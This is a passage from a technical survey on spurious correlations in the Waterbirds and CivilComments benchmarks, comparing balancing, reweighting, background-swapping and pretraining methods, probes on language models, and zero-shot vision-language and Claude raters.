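Balancing the labels in Waterbirds makes landbirds on water as rare as waterbirds on land, but the background still matches the bird in 95% of the images.

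Balancing the labels in CivilComments turns the mention of an identity into a shortcut that works on its own, though not very well. In the original data, only 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, so the most accurate rule based on mentions alone would never flag a comment. With balanced labels, the share rises to 61%, compared with 40% for the other comments. Flagging only the comments that mention an identity would then classify 60% of all comments correctly. The odds of toxicity are 2.3 times as high with a mention as without one, both before and after balancing.

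Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and BERT on CivilComments. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives average worst-group accuracy for the best settings.

| Method | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 61.3% |
| Labels balanced by reweighting | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| Labels balanced by subsampling | 82.4% | 51.2% |
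| Groups balanced by reweighting | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups balanced by subsampling | 89.1% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 69.9% |

On CivilComments, reweighting to balance the labels raised accuracy by 6.2 points, and balancing the groups as well added another 4.5. More than half of the gain therefore came from correcting the rarity of toxic comments. LaBonte and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they retrained only the last layer. Averaged over four datasets, balancing the labels reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy achieved by balancing the groups. On Waterbirds, reweighting to balance the labels added only 0.6 points.

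Subsampling the labels hurt worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, and the loss of data alone can't explain it. Accuracy was 20 points lower than after subsampling the groups, even though subsampling the labels leaves more comments (about 61,000, compared with 51,000). The balance of labels can't fully explain the drop either, because reweighting produces the same balance and scored 67.5%. A combination of the two seems more likely. Subsampling the labels removes almost 80,000 harmless comments that mention an identity, which are the examples that contradict the shortcut, and leaves the correlation intact.

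The most surprising result in the table is ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds, which is 22 points above the best ERM result of Sagawa and colleagues with the same architecture and dataset. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, including much smaller batches, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Balancing the groups by subsampling improved on this baseline by less than four points.

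Much of the benefit of group labels comes from using them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 10.4 points for group subsampling across four datasets. When they used worst-group validation accuracy, ERM and group DRO differed by only 7 points. A method's gain over ERM can therefore depend as much on how carefully ERM was tuned as on the method itself.

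### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

Training on balanced groups requires someone to annotate the background of every image or the identities mentioned in every comment. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Just Train Twice* by using a first model's mistakes to find the minority examples. They train this model by ERM for a limited number of epochs and put the training examples it misclassifies into an error set. They then train a second model by ERM on the full dataset, repeating each error-set example $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

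Suppose the first model classifies Waterbirds images by the background alone. Its error set would contain exactly the 240 minority images. Repeating each of them 19 times gives

$$184\times19=3{,}496\qquad\text{and}\qquad 56\times19=1{,}064,$$

almost the same as the 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background would no longer predict the label, although nobody had annotated a background. Repeating them 100 times would reverse the correlation, with 84% of the images then showing a bird on the wrong background.

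The method works only if the first model makes mistakes because it relies on the shortcut. A ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs fits every training image, so the error set is empty and the second model is just another ERM model. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training the first model early. If they stop too early, however, the error set contains too many majority-group images. After one epoch, the network in the original Waterbirds experiments had an average training accuracy of 86.2%, or about 660 errors. Even if those errors included all 240 minority images, over 400 would come from the majority groups, and repeating those majority images would reinforce the correlation.

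Liu and colleagues choose the stopping time and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ using a validation set with group labels, so the method still needs some annotations. Across Waterbirds, CivilComments, CelebA and MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, which is about 75% of the gain from group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. It also did much better than a method that recomputes the highest-loss examples throughout training instead of fixing the error set once.

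Most of that advantage disappeared in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. Just Train Twice reached 85.6% on Waterbirds, the same as their well-tuned ERM, and 67.8% on CivilComments, the same as reweighting the labels. The CivilComments result makes sense if the first model mostly misses toxic comments, as ERM models tend to do. Repeating the comments it got wrong then mainly increases the share of toxic comments in the training data.

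### Which images fill each group

Balancing methods treat all the images in a group as interchangeable. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, tested a related assumption by training ResNet-50s on subsets with the same group sizes but different images. Each subset contained 10% of the Waterbirds training set, or about 480 images. They also gave test images four replacement backgrounds each and counted how often a network classified the bird correctly on all four.

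| Subset | Minority images | Worst-group accuracy | Correct on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Selected for rare visual patterns | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |
| Random, same group sizes | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Easy images, same group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Difficult images, same group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |

The selected subset comes from the researchers' own method. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's features down into recurring visual patterns, such as a type of beak or a branch. It then adds images one at a time to maximise

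$$\sum_c\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\in S}x_{i,c}\Big),$$

where $x_{i,c}$ measures how strongly pattern $c$ appears in image $i$ and $S$ is the subset so far. Because of the logarithm, another image with a common pattern adds little, while a rare pattern adds a lot. The method also gives images credit for patterns that their nearest neighbours share, so that it doesn't simply collect oddities. It uses no group labels, yet it raised the share of minority images from 4.0% to 18.8%.

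Choosing images at random but matching this subset's group sizes raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, so group composition accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained. But which images were chosen within each group mattered just as much. Easy images gave 64.0% and difficult ones gave 52.2%, which is no better than a random subset with less than a quarter as many minority images.

The memorisation theory may explain this. If the bird in a difficult photograph is small, partly hidden or unusual, the core feature is noisy, and it may be easier for a network to memorise the photograph than to learn from it. Difficult minority images would then increase the group's size without helping the network learn much about birds. Just Train Twice could have the same problem, since a model's mistakes include many difficult examples.

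The network trained on difficult images had the same worst-group accuracy as those trained on ordinary random subsets, but the last column shows that it was right on all four backgrounds 16 points more often. It probably relied less on the background and was worse at recognising some of the birds. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish reliance on the background from failure to recognise the bird.

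The selected subset's five-point advantage over random images with the same group sizes is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the number of neighbours in their method, worst-group accuracy varied between 62.8% and 71.5% with no clear trend. The differences of 11 or 12 points are harder to dismiss, but they also come from one dataset and very small training sets.

### Replacing the background

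Researchers can also make new images in which the background doesn't match the bird, rather than choosing among existing ones. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) first have a person mark roughly which patches of 287 training images contain the bird. A small network learns from these marks to find the bird in all the other images. A generative model then fills the holes left in the backgrounds where the birds were cut out. During training, the program pastes each bird, slightly resized, moved or rotated, onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

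They tested a ResNet-50 on the usual training set and on one without any minority images, where the correlation is perfect. Unlike Idrissi and colleagues, they used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

| Method | Worst group, usual training set | Worst group, no minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with strong generic augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
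| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Background swapping did almost as well without minority images as with them. The quality of the new backgrounds mattered little, and filling the holes with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Accurate masks mattered more, because accuracy dropped sharply when the masks missed parts of the bird, although marking too much of the image as bird was nearly harmless. Variety alone is not enough, since generic augmentation, which blends images, pastes random patches between them and changes colours, didn't help at all.

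Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for this method. The method more or less repeats the way the dataset was built, but without the correlation, so the training images look much like the balanced test set. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 72.5% in one version of the task but didn't improve in another, where ERM already reached 89.1%.

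Other researchers generate new scenes. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) used an image generator to give every bird four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. With the originals, this made 23,780 images. Two of the four new backgrounds match the bird, so the share of images with a matching background falls from 95% to 59%.

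They then trained a ResNet-50 to produce similar features for the same bird on different backgrounds, before fine-tuning it with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Without the feature-alignment step, it was 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO on the original images, so the generated images alone brought no visible benefit. The full method did about the same as last-layer retraining, for which they list 92.3%. It had a clearer advantage on photographs of cats and dogs in new surroundings, with 81.7% against 72.8% for last-layer retraining.

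CivilComments has no direct equivalent, because swapping or deleting the group in a hostile comment may change whether the comment is toxic. Adding harmless text that mentions the affected groups, as Dixon and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### When the correlation is perfect

The results without minority images follow from a simple argument. Suppose the background matches the bird in every training image, and compare a rule that uses only the bird with one that uses only the background. If both are equally confident, they give identical outputs on the training set, so for any weights $w_i$,

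$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_{\text{bird}}(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_{\text{background}}(x_i),y_i\big).$$

No choice of weights can favour the bird rule. Subsampling can't either, because it amounts to setting some weights to zero. Group DRO has only two groups left, one for each label, so it can only balance the labels. In the experiment by Roder and Schweighofer, it scored 27.6%, no better than ERM. Just Train Twice has no minority images to find, and if its first model used the background perfectly, the error set would be empty.

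When bird and background are perfectly correlated, the labels don't determine which of them the network learns to use. That depends on the network's architecture, pretraining and training method. Networks don't always learn to use only the background. A pretrained network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained with a perfect correlation could still classify birds on a plain grey background.

Making such a network use the bird reliably requires information beyond the original images and labels. A few minority examples can provide it, as they did when Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network trained without them. Last-layer retraining reached only 15.1% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment, presumably because the retraining data contained no minority images either.

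In background swapping, a person marks the birds with masks that show which part of the image the label refers to. Pasting a bird onto other backgrounds assumes that its label stays the same. If the label were assumed to describe the scene instead, the same cut-outs and backgrounds would train a network to tell land from water.

Reweighting becomes fragile even before the correlation is perfect. If 99% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird, the Waterbirds training set would have about 48 minority images, only 11 of them waterbirds on land. Each would need 99 times the weight of a majority image with the same label to cancel the correlation, and a ResNet-50 could easily memorise all 48. CivilComments is far from this limit because its training set has more than 90,000 harmless comments that mention an identity.

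## Whether newer pretrained models still rely on these cues

Most of the experiments so far used BERT or a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Newer models learn from far more images and text during pretraining, and researchers apply them to Waterbirds and CivilComments in two ways. In zero-shot use, they give the model the class names without training it on the dataset, so any reliance on the background must come from pretraining or the wording of the prompt. Alternatively, they train the model, or a small classifier on top of it, on the skewed data, which can add a shortcut or strengthen an existing one.

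### CLIP and SigLIP 2 without training on Waterbirds

CLIP and SigLIP 2 are vision-language models. Each has an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$, and pretraining teaches them to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. To classify a bird, researchers compare the image's vector with those of two descriptions. For CLIP, *SAGE* (2025), which presents a method for choosing better descriptions, uses "an image of landbird" and "an image of waterbird" as its baseline. If all vectors have length 1, the score is

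$$f(x)=\big(h(\text{waterbird})-h(\text{landbird})\big)\cdot g(x),$$

and a positive score means "waterbird". This is a linear layer like the one refitted in last-layer retraining, but its weights come from words instead of labeled images.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports zero-shot worst-group accuracies of 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, compared with average accuracies of 74.5% and 72.4%. The test set balances the four groups, so a rule that used only the background would average 50%.

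Both models evidently have trouble with some combinations of bird and background, but the background may not be the only reason. The class names contain the words "water" and "land", so a description of a waterbird may also resemble an image of a lake. Unless researchers have corrected the labels, a zero-shot model also loses accuracy when it correctly classifies the mislabeled songbirds, and it has no training images from which to learn these exceptions.

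Zero-shot scores for CLIP also vary between tests. Roder and Schweighofer report only 31.5% worst-group accuracy, 20 points lower. CLIP has many versions, and both the version and the text descriptions used can change the result. Roder and Schweighofer also tested SAM 3, which finds objects in an image from a text description, and it reached 38.0% worst-group accuracy.

### Qwen3-VL and the instruction to ignore the background

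Qwen3-VL-Thinking did much better in the same comparison, with 70.6% worst-group accuracy and an 86.5% average. It is an open-weight model that takes images and text and writes out a chain of reasoning before answering. Its worst-group accuracy was still about four points below a ResNet-50 trained by ERM on the usual skewed images (74.9%) and 20 points below last-layer retraining, but far above a ResNet-50 trained without minority images (33.4%).

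However, Roder and Schweighofer instructed Qwen3-VL to ignore the background. This told the model which attribute was spurious, whereas a model trained with ERM must learn this from 240 minority images. The 70.6% therefore measures how well Qwen3-VL follows a warning about the shortcut, not what it would do if a user simply asked which type of bird was in the picture.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, measured how much such an instruction helps. They tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including a version of Qwen3-VL, with and without a prompt to base the answer on the bird. The prompt raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 1.8 to 4.0 points. It also reduced the share of visual details in the models' written reasoning that came from the background. If the effect on the worst group is similar,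 Qwen3-VL would score somewhat below 70.6% without the instruction, but the worst group could gain more than the average.

Bae and colleagues also examined whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They added misleading objects to ordinary photographs, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of the details in its reasoning came from the added objects, and near zero when more than half did. Accuracy improved when the researchers blocked the final answer's access to the parts of the reasoning about those objects. The answer therefore depended at least partly on the written reasoning, which was not just a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

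The model's developers may also have included Waterbirds images, or the CUB photographs behind them, in its training data, since both have been public for years. "Zero-shot" means only that the researchers did not train the model on the dataset themselves. Training on the CUB photographs with their species names would help the model recognise the birds on any background. The benefit of labeled Waterbirds training images is less clear, because the background matches the bird in 95% of them. Neither study separates these effects. Exposure seems more likely to have raised the score than lowered it, which makes 70.6% less impressive.

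As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of GPT, Gemini or Claude models on Waterbirds. The Qwen3-VL result is not enough to tell how they would perform, because it comes from one open model tested with one prompt.

### Missing and misleading cues in ordinary photographs

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) left Waterbirds out of *SpurLens*, arguing that it does not challenge multimodal language models in zero-shot use. Qwen3-VL's errors suggest that Waterbirds is harder than they claimed. The *SpurLens* test uses ordinary photographs, so it avoids the cut-out birds and unfamiliar class names of Waterbirds.

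For each type of object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers ask the model under test whether it can see the object, using three differently worded questions, and compare the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{cue present})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{cue absent}).$$

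They calculate the gap separately for photographs that contain the object, where "yes" is correct, and for photographs that don't, where "yes" is a hallucination. The table gives results on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | Object hallucinated, cue present | Object hallucinated, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
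| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

Without the cue, Qwen3.5, the newest of the three models, recognised objects more reliably than the others, but its accuracy still fell by about 10 points. In one example, a bird feeder led another model, LLaVA, to report a bird that wasn't there.

These gaps are larger than those for a typical cue, because the researchers kept only the cue with the largest gap for each object. They checked the gaps against a random baseline, and chance alone does not seem to explain them. It is harder to rule out other differences between photographs with and without the usual cue. For example, a fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that comparing photographs in which a cue happens to be present or absent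 measures a correlation, not the cue's causal effect. Waterbirds has an advantage here, because the same mixture of species appears on both backgrounds.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to remove the gaps by changing the prompts. One prompt told the models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, much like the instruction to Qwen3-VL. On photographs that contained the object, the gap shrank from 10.4 to 8.6 points for Llama-3.2 but grew from about 6 to 8 points for both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA. All three models hallucinated more often when a cue was present, and LLaVA's rate nearly doubled, from 12.5% to 24.6%. Prompts that named the strongest cue for each object did not help much either.

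The difference in tasks may explain the contrast with the small gains on Waterbirds. Every Waterbirds image contains a bird, so an instruction to focus on the main object is always appropriate. When the object may be absent, the same instruction could make the model more likely to report one that isn't there.

Part of the problem lies in the image encoder. Hosseini and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to a vision encoder's features, without any language model, and found an average gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model. The gap varied with the images used to fit the regression. A prompt cannot change the features the encoder computes, which may be why prompting had so little effect.

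### Training CLIP and SigLIP 2 on skewed images

Zaazou and Thomas also trained classifiers on Waterbirds, with the background matching the bird type in 95% or 100% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the same balanced test set as before. The last two rows use additional training images, described below.

| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
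|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Linear classifier, then fine-tuning | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Classifier pretrained on random backgrounds | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Background-invariant pretraining | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

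The first two rows use the same image features and differ only in the linear layer. At 95% correlation, training improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot use by 10 points for CLIP and 17 for SigLIP 2. The labeled images evidently provided more information about the two classes than their names did, and the minority images limited the classifier's reliance on the background. At 100% correlation, training on the same number of labels lowered worst-group accuracy to less than half its zero-shot level. The encoder hadn't changed, so the skewed labels must have made the new layer rely more on the background.

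Pretraining on captions therefore gave little protection when the correlation was perfect. ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet did no worse, at 33% to 38% in the experiments described earlier. The comparison is rough because those experiments trained every layer of the ResNet-50s, but fine-tuning the encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 as well didn't help when the correlation was perfect.

The newer models do offer good features. With last-layer retraining on group-balanced data, both exceeded 91%, so a linear layer could distinguish the birds without depending on the background. Izmailov and colleagues similarly found that better pretraining greatly improves the result after retraining, while ordinary ERM results can remain poor. This also helps reconcile the results here with the benefit that Pham and colleagues found from larger pretrained models. Better features make it easier for the classifier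 to use the bird, but the training labels still influence whether it does.

### Pretraining for background invariance

Zaazou and Thomas designed their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), around an observation about vision-language models: the vector for a composite image is close to the sum of the vectors for the object and the background. They measured this with 300,000 composites of COCO objects on Places backgrounds. If $v_o$, $v_b$ and $v_{o,b}$ are the vectors for the object, background and composite, the score is the cosine similarity

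$$S=\frac{v_{o,b}\cdot(v_o+v_b)}{\lVert v_{o,b}\rVert\,\lVert v_o+v_b\rVert}.$$

For encoders of similar size, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 to 0.75 for models trained to classify ImageNet images. The score also rises when all of a model's vectors are alike, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the parts are separate. If every pair of images had a similarity of 0.7, a composite would score 0.76 even with two unrelated images.

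If the approximation holds, averaging can remove what is specific to a background. In the first phase of BAP, the researchers paste one cut-out object $x$ onto $K$ random backgrounds $b_k$, compute the vector for each composite with a frozen encoder, and average:

$$\bar z=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(x\text{ on }b_k)\;\approx\; v_x+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{b_k}.$$

The second term approaches the mean of all backgrounds as $K$ grows, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. This mean is the same for waterbirds and landbirds, so it does not help distinguish them. The average, rescaled to length 1, is the object's anchor $a_x$.

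In the second phase, they train the encoder to map the object to its anchor on any new background, by minimising

$$1-\frac{g(x\text{ on }b)\cdot a_x}{\lVert g(x\text{ on }b)\rVert}.$$

This penalises the encoder when changing the background changes the vector. They then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary linear classifier on the skewed dataset. Worst-group accuracy was almost the same at 95% and 100% correlation, because the classifier could no longer get much information about the background from the features.

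The anchors keep the features useful. In one ablation, the researchers replaced them with two random vectors, one for each class. The model still reached 90.2% accuracy on synthetic images, but its accuracy on real photographs fell sharply, to 11.7% in one case.

The result is consistent with the argument that no reweighting can make a network rely on the bird instead of the background when the correlation is perfect, because the cut-out objects provide information that the skewed training set lacks, as the masks do in background swapping. For Waterbirds, Zaazou and Thomas made the composites from CUB birds and Places backgrounds, the same sources as the benchmark. The encoder was therefore pretrained on images of waterbirds on land, although the linear classifier was not trained on any.

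To measure how much of the gain came from these extra images, they trained a control on the same composites with class labels and the usual cross-entropy loss. At 100% correlation, the control raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 71.4%, and BAP raised it to 91.8%. Random backgrounds alone thus accounted for about 70% of CLIP's improvement and 78% of SigLIP 2's. A ResNet-50 with background swapping reached 92.2% in a similar setting, so the stronger pretrained models have no visible advantage on Waterbirds once random backgrounds break the correlation.

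BAP also helped on real photographs. In a test with two pairs of bird species, it improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders. In a test of distinguishing cars from trucks, the gain over the original CLIP features was 30 points, even though the researchers had left trucks out of the pretraining images. The method works only when the cue is spatially separate from the object, and it makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

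BAP raised SigLIP 2's average zero-shot accuracy from 72.4% to 88.7% without any labeled training on Waterbirds, but raised its worst-group accuracy only from 50.9% to 59.1%. A linear classifier on the same encoder reached over 92%, so the remaining zero-shot errors can't be due mainly to missing information about the birds. They may occur because the class descriptions fit the dataset's labels poorly, or because the extra training weakened the match between images and text.

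### BERT and RoBERTa on comments

For text, stronger pretraining can reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut and leave another in place. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer and on more text. Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models with ERM and compared them on CivilComments and on HANS, which tests whether a language-inference model relies on shared words.

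| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS accuracy, ERM | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| CivilComments worst group, ERM | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| CivilComments worst group, last-layer retraining | 71.8% | 72.1% |

RoBERTa was far more robust on language inference but slightly worse on CivilComments, by 3.3 points. That difference is larger than the variation between runs, although each model was run only three times. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that stronger pretraining overcomes shortcuts based on shared words but doesn't separate demographic identity from toxicity.

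A plausible reason is that the right answer in language inference depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that identifies this relationship accurately gains little from counting shared words. On CivilComments, the mention of a group can still help a model predict the raters' judgment, even if its language understanding improves.

But the worst-group scores are weak evidence for the explanation, because they also depend on how readily a model labels any comment toxic, and RoBERTa may have a higher threshold for doing so. The two models performed equally well after last-layer retraining, so RoBERTa's features were no worse for this task. The evidence that both models use identity terms comes mainly from the edited comments.

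### Identity terms and probes on language models

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tested two more recent language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, by fitting linear probes to their frozen internal features. The probes for Civil Comments predicted toxicity, and the spurious attribute was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. Klein resampled the training comments to vary the correlation. In the correlated set, 90% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones mentioned these groups, and in the decorrelated set half of each did.

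To measure a probe's sensitivity, Klein replaced the identity terms with Christian or straight equivalents, and in another 400 comments replaced "Christian" with "Muslim". Sensitivity is the resulting change in the toxicity score divided by the average difference in score between toxic and non-toxic comments. A value of 0.4 means that changing only the group moves the score by 40% of that average difference. The table shows results for probes on Qwen2.5-7B whose AUC was within 0.01 of the best.

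| Measure | Correlated training | Decorrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Best AUC, test data with the same correlation | 0.932 | 0.829 |
| Sensitivity to swapped identity terms | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| AUC on comments that break the correlation | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

An AUC below 0.5 in the last row means that the probes usually gave harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Probes trained on the same frozen features with decorrelated data barely responded to the swap. This suggests that most of the reliance came from the skewed training data, since a linear classifier did not have to use these identities to predict toxicity from the pretrained features.

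An experiment on product reviews supports this interpretation. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. When Klein made these words correlate with negative sentiment in the training sample, probes became at least as sensitive to them as to negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews.

To reduce the sensitivity, Klein estimated the directions in the features that encoded the identity mention, removed them, and fitted a new probe. Klein then chose among all the probes by their AUC on comments that break the correlation. This reduced sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.31 to 0.11 for Gemma-2, but AUC on the correlated comments fell by about 0.035 for both. In the paper's four main settings, the same procedure lowered AUC by at most 0.007. The larger drop for comments is unsurprising, because the test data contained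 the same correlation and the identity mention helped predict the label.

The 90% setting is much more extreme than the real dataset. If the WILDS test set has the same balance of labels as the training set, at most about 19% of its toxic comments mention Muslims or LGBTQ people, compared with at most 7% of its non-toxic ones. The swaps are also hard to validate. Two language models judged whether each edit changed the group without changing the toxicity or much else, and both accepted only 13% of the main swaps and 29% of the reverse ones. For example, replacing "gay" in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes the claim as well as the group. Klein therefore reports these results only in an appendix. The results concern probes on a model's features, and the model itself might answer differently if asked whether a comment was toxic.

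### Claude models as toxicity raters

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, the same question as the human raters for 1.25 million Civil Comments, without training it on the dataset. Haiku classified 22% of the comments as toxic, while a majority of human raters did so for 7.6%.

Haiku's mistakes depended heavily on the word "you", a cue that also affected BERT. Among comments that the human majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged one reply that recommended an "awesome article" to "you", but not the same reply with "they" instead.

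A low threshold for toxicity can't fully explain this. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models on a smaller sample, and made each model flag only as many comments as the human majority did. Even then, all seven models, including Haiku, were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity rose with depth according to Haiku's labels but fell slightly according to the human labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of this false increase.

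No one had trained these models on a skewed sample for the experiment, so the cue must have come from their earlier training or from how they interpreted the question. Zero-shot use avoids the correlations in a new training set but keeps any that the model has already learned. The results for "you" don't show whether Haiku or Sonnet also flags harmless comments for mentioning Muslims or gay people. Answering that would require their error rates for each identity, preferably measured when the models flag the same share of comments overall as the human raters.

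## Whether the two benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure

Most of the evidence so far consists of worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CivilComments, which researchers also use to decide which training method protects best against spurious correlations. Using them this way makes sense only if a higher score means less reliance on the spurious cue, and if a method that does well on one benchmark also does well on others that test the same thing.

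### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds and CivilComments, by training over 10,000 models. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used these results to check whether methods that scored well on one dataset also scored well on the others. Last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of things in six contexts, such as grass or rock. Across all the methods, scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, and had only a mild positive correlation even with scores on CelebA.

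The contrast with NICO++ is less certain than it seems. Sixty classes and six contexts make up to 360 groups, with about 49 test images each, so the standard error for a single group's accuracy is about 7 points. Some class-context combinations are also missing from the training set, which makes NICO++ a different kind of test. The ranking of methods also depends on what information they are given. When neither training nor validation uses group labels, Yang and colleagues report that last-layer retraining ranks first on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

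### Three requirements and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark on spurious correlations:

- Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- Different methods should get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
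- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train the same network twice, once by ERM ($M_{\text{ERM}}$) and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size ($M_{\text{RW}}$). They then compare how much probability the two models give to the correct labels $Y$ of the inputs $X$ in the worst test group (WG):

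$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

For example, if ERM gives a puffin in a forest a 20% chance of being a waterbird and the reweighted model gives it 70%, that image contributes $\ln(0.7/0.2)\approx1.25$. A large $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group. A value near zero means that it makes no difference. (The published values are small enough that they are presumably averages per example, since a sum over hundreds of images would be far larger.)

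The last column below shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows. A value of 0.41 means the correlation between two benchmarks' scores drops by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM (points) | Spread between methods (points) | Fall in agreement per unit of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
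| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and CivilComments meet all three requirements. MultiNLI separates groups and methods but doesn't agree more with similar benchmarks than with others. ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, meets none of the requirements, perhaps partly because this version has no background labels, so its "groups" are the object classes.

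The $K$ of 0.30 for CivilComments is only weak evidence that it meets the third requirement. Bell and colleagues computed $K$ with BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images, and they say that values from the two networks can't be compared. The only other text benchmark in their study is MultiNLI, which they reject, so they have no suitable benchmark to compare with CivilComments. They leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for this reason.

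Bell and colleagues also tested whether $K$ helps a developer choose a method. For each of eight datasets, they picked the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. Their pick beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks on six of the eight datasets, but never by more than 2.2 points. On one dataset it was 3.6 points worse.

### How the construction sets the difficulty

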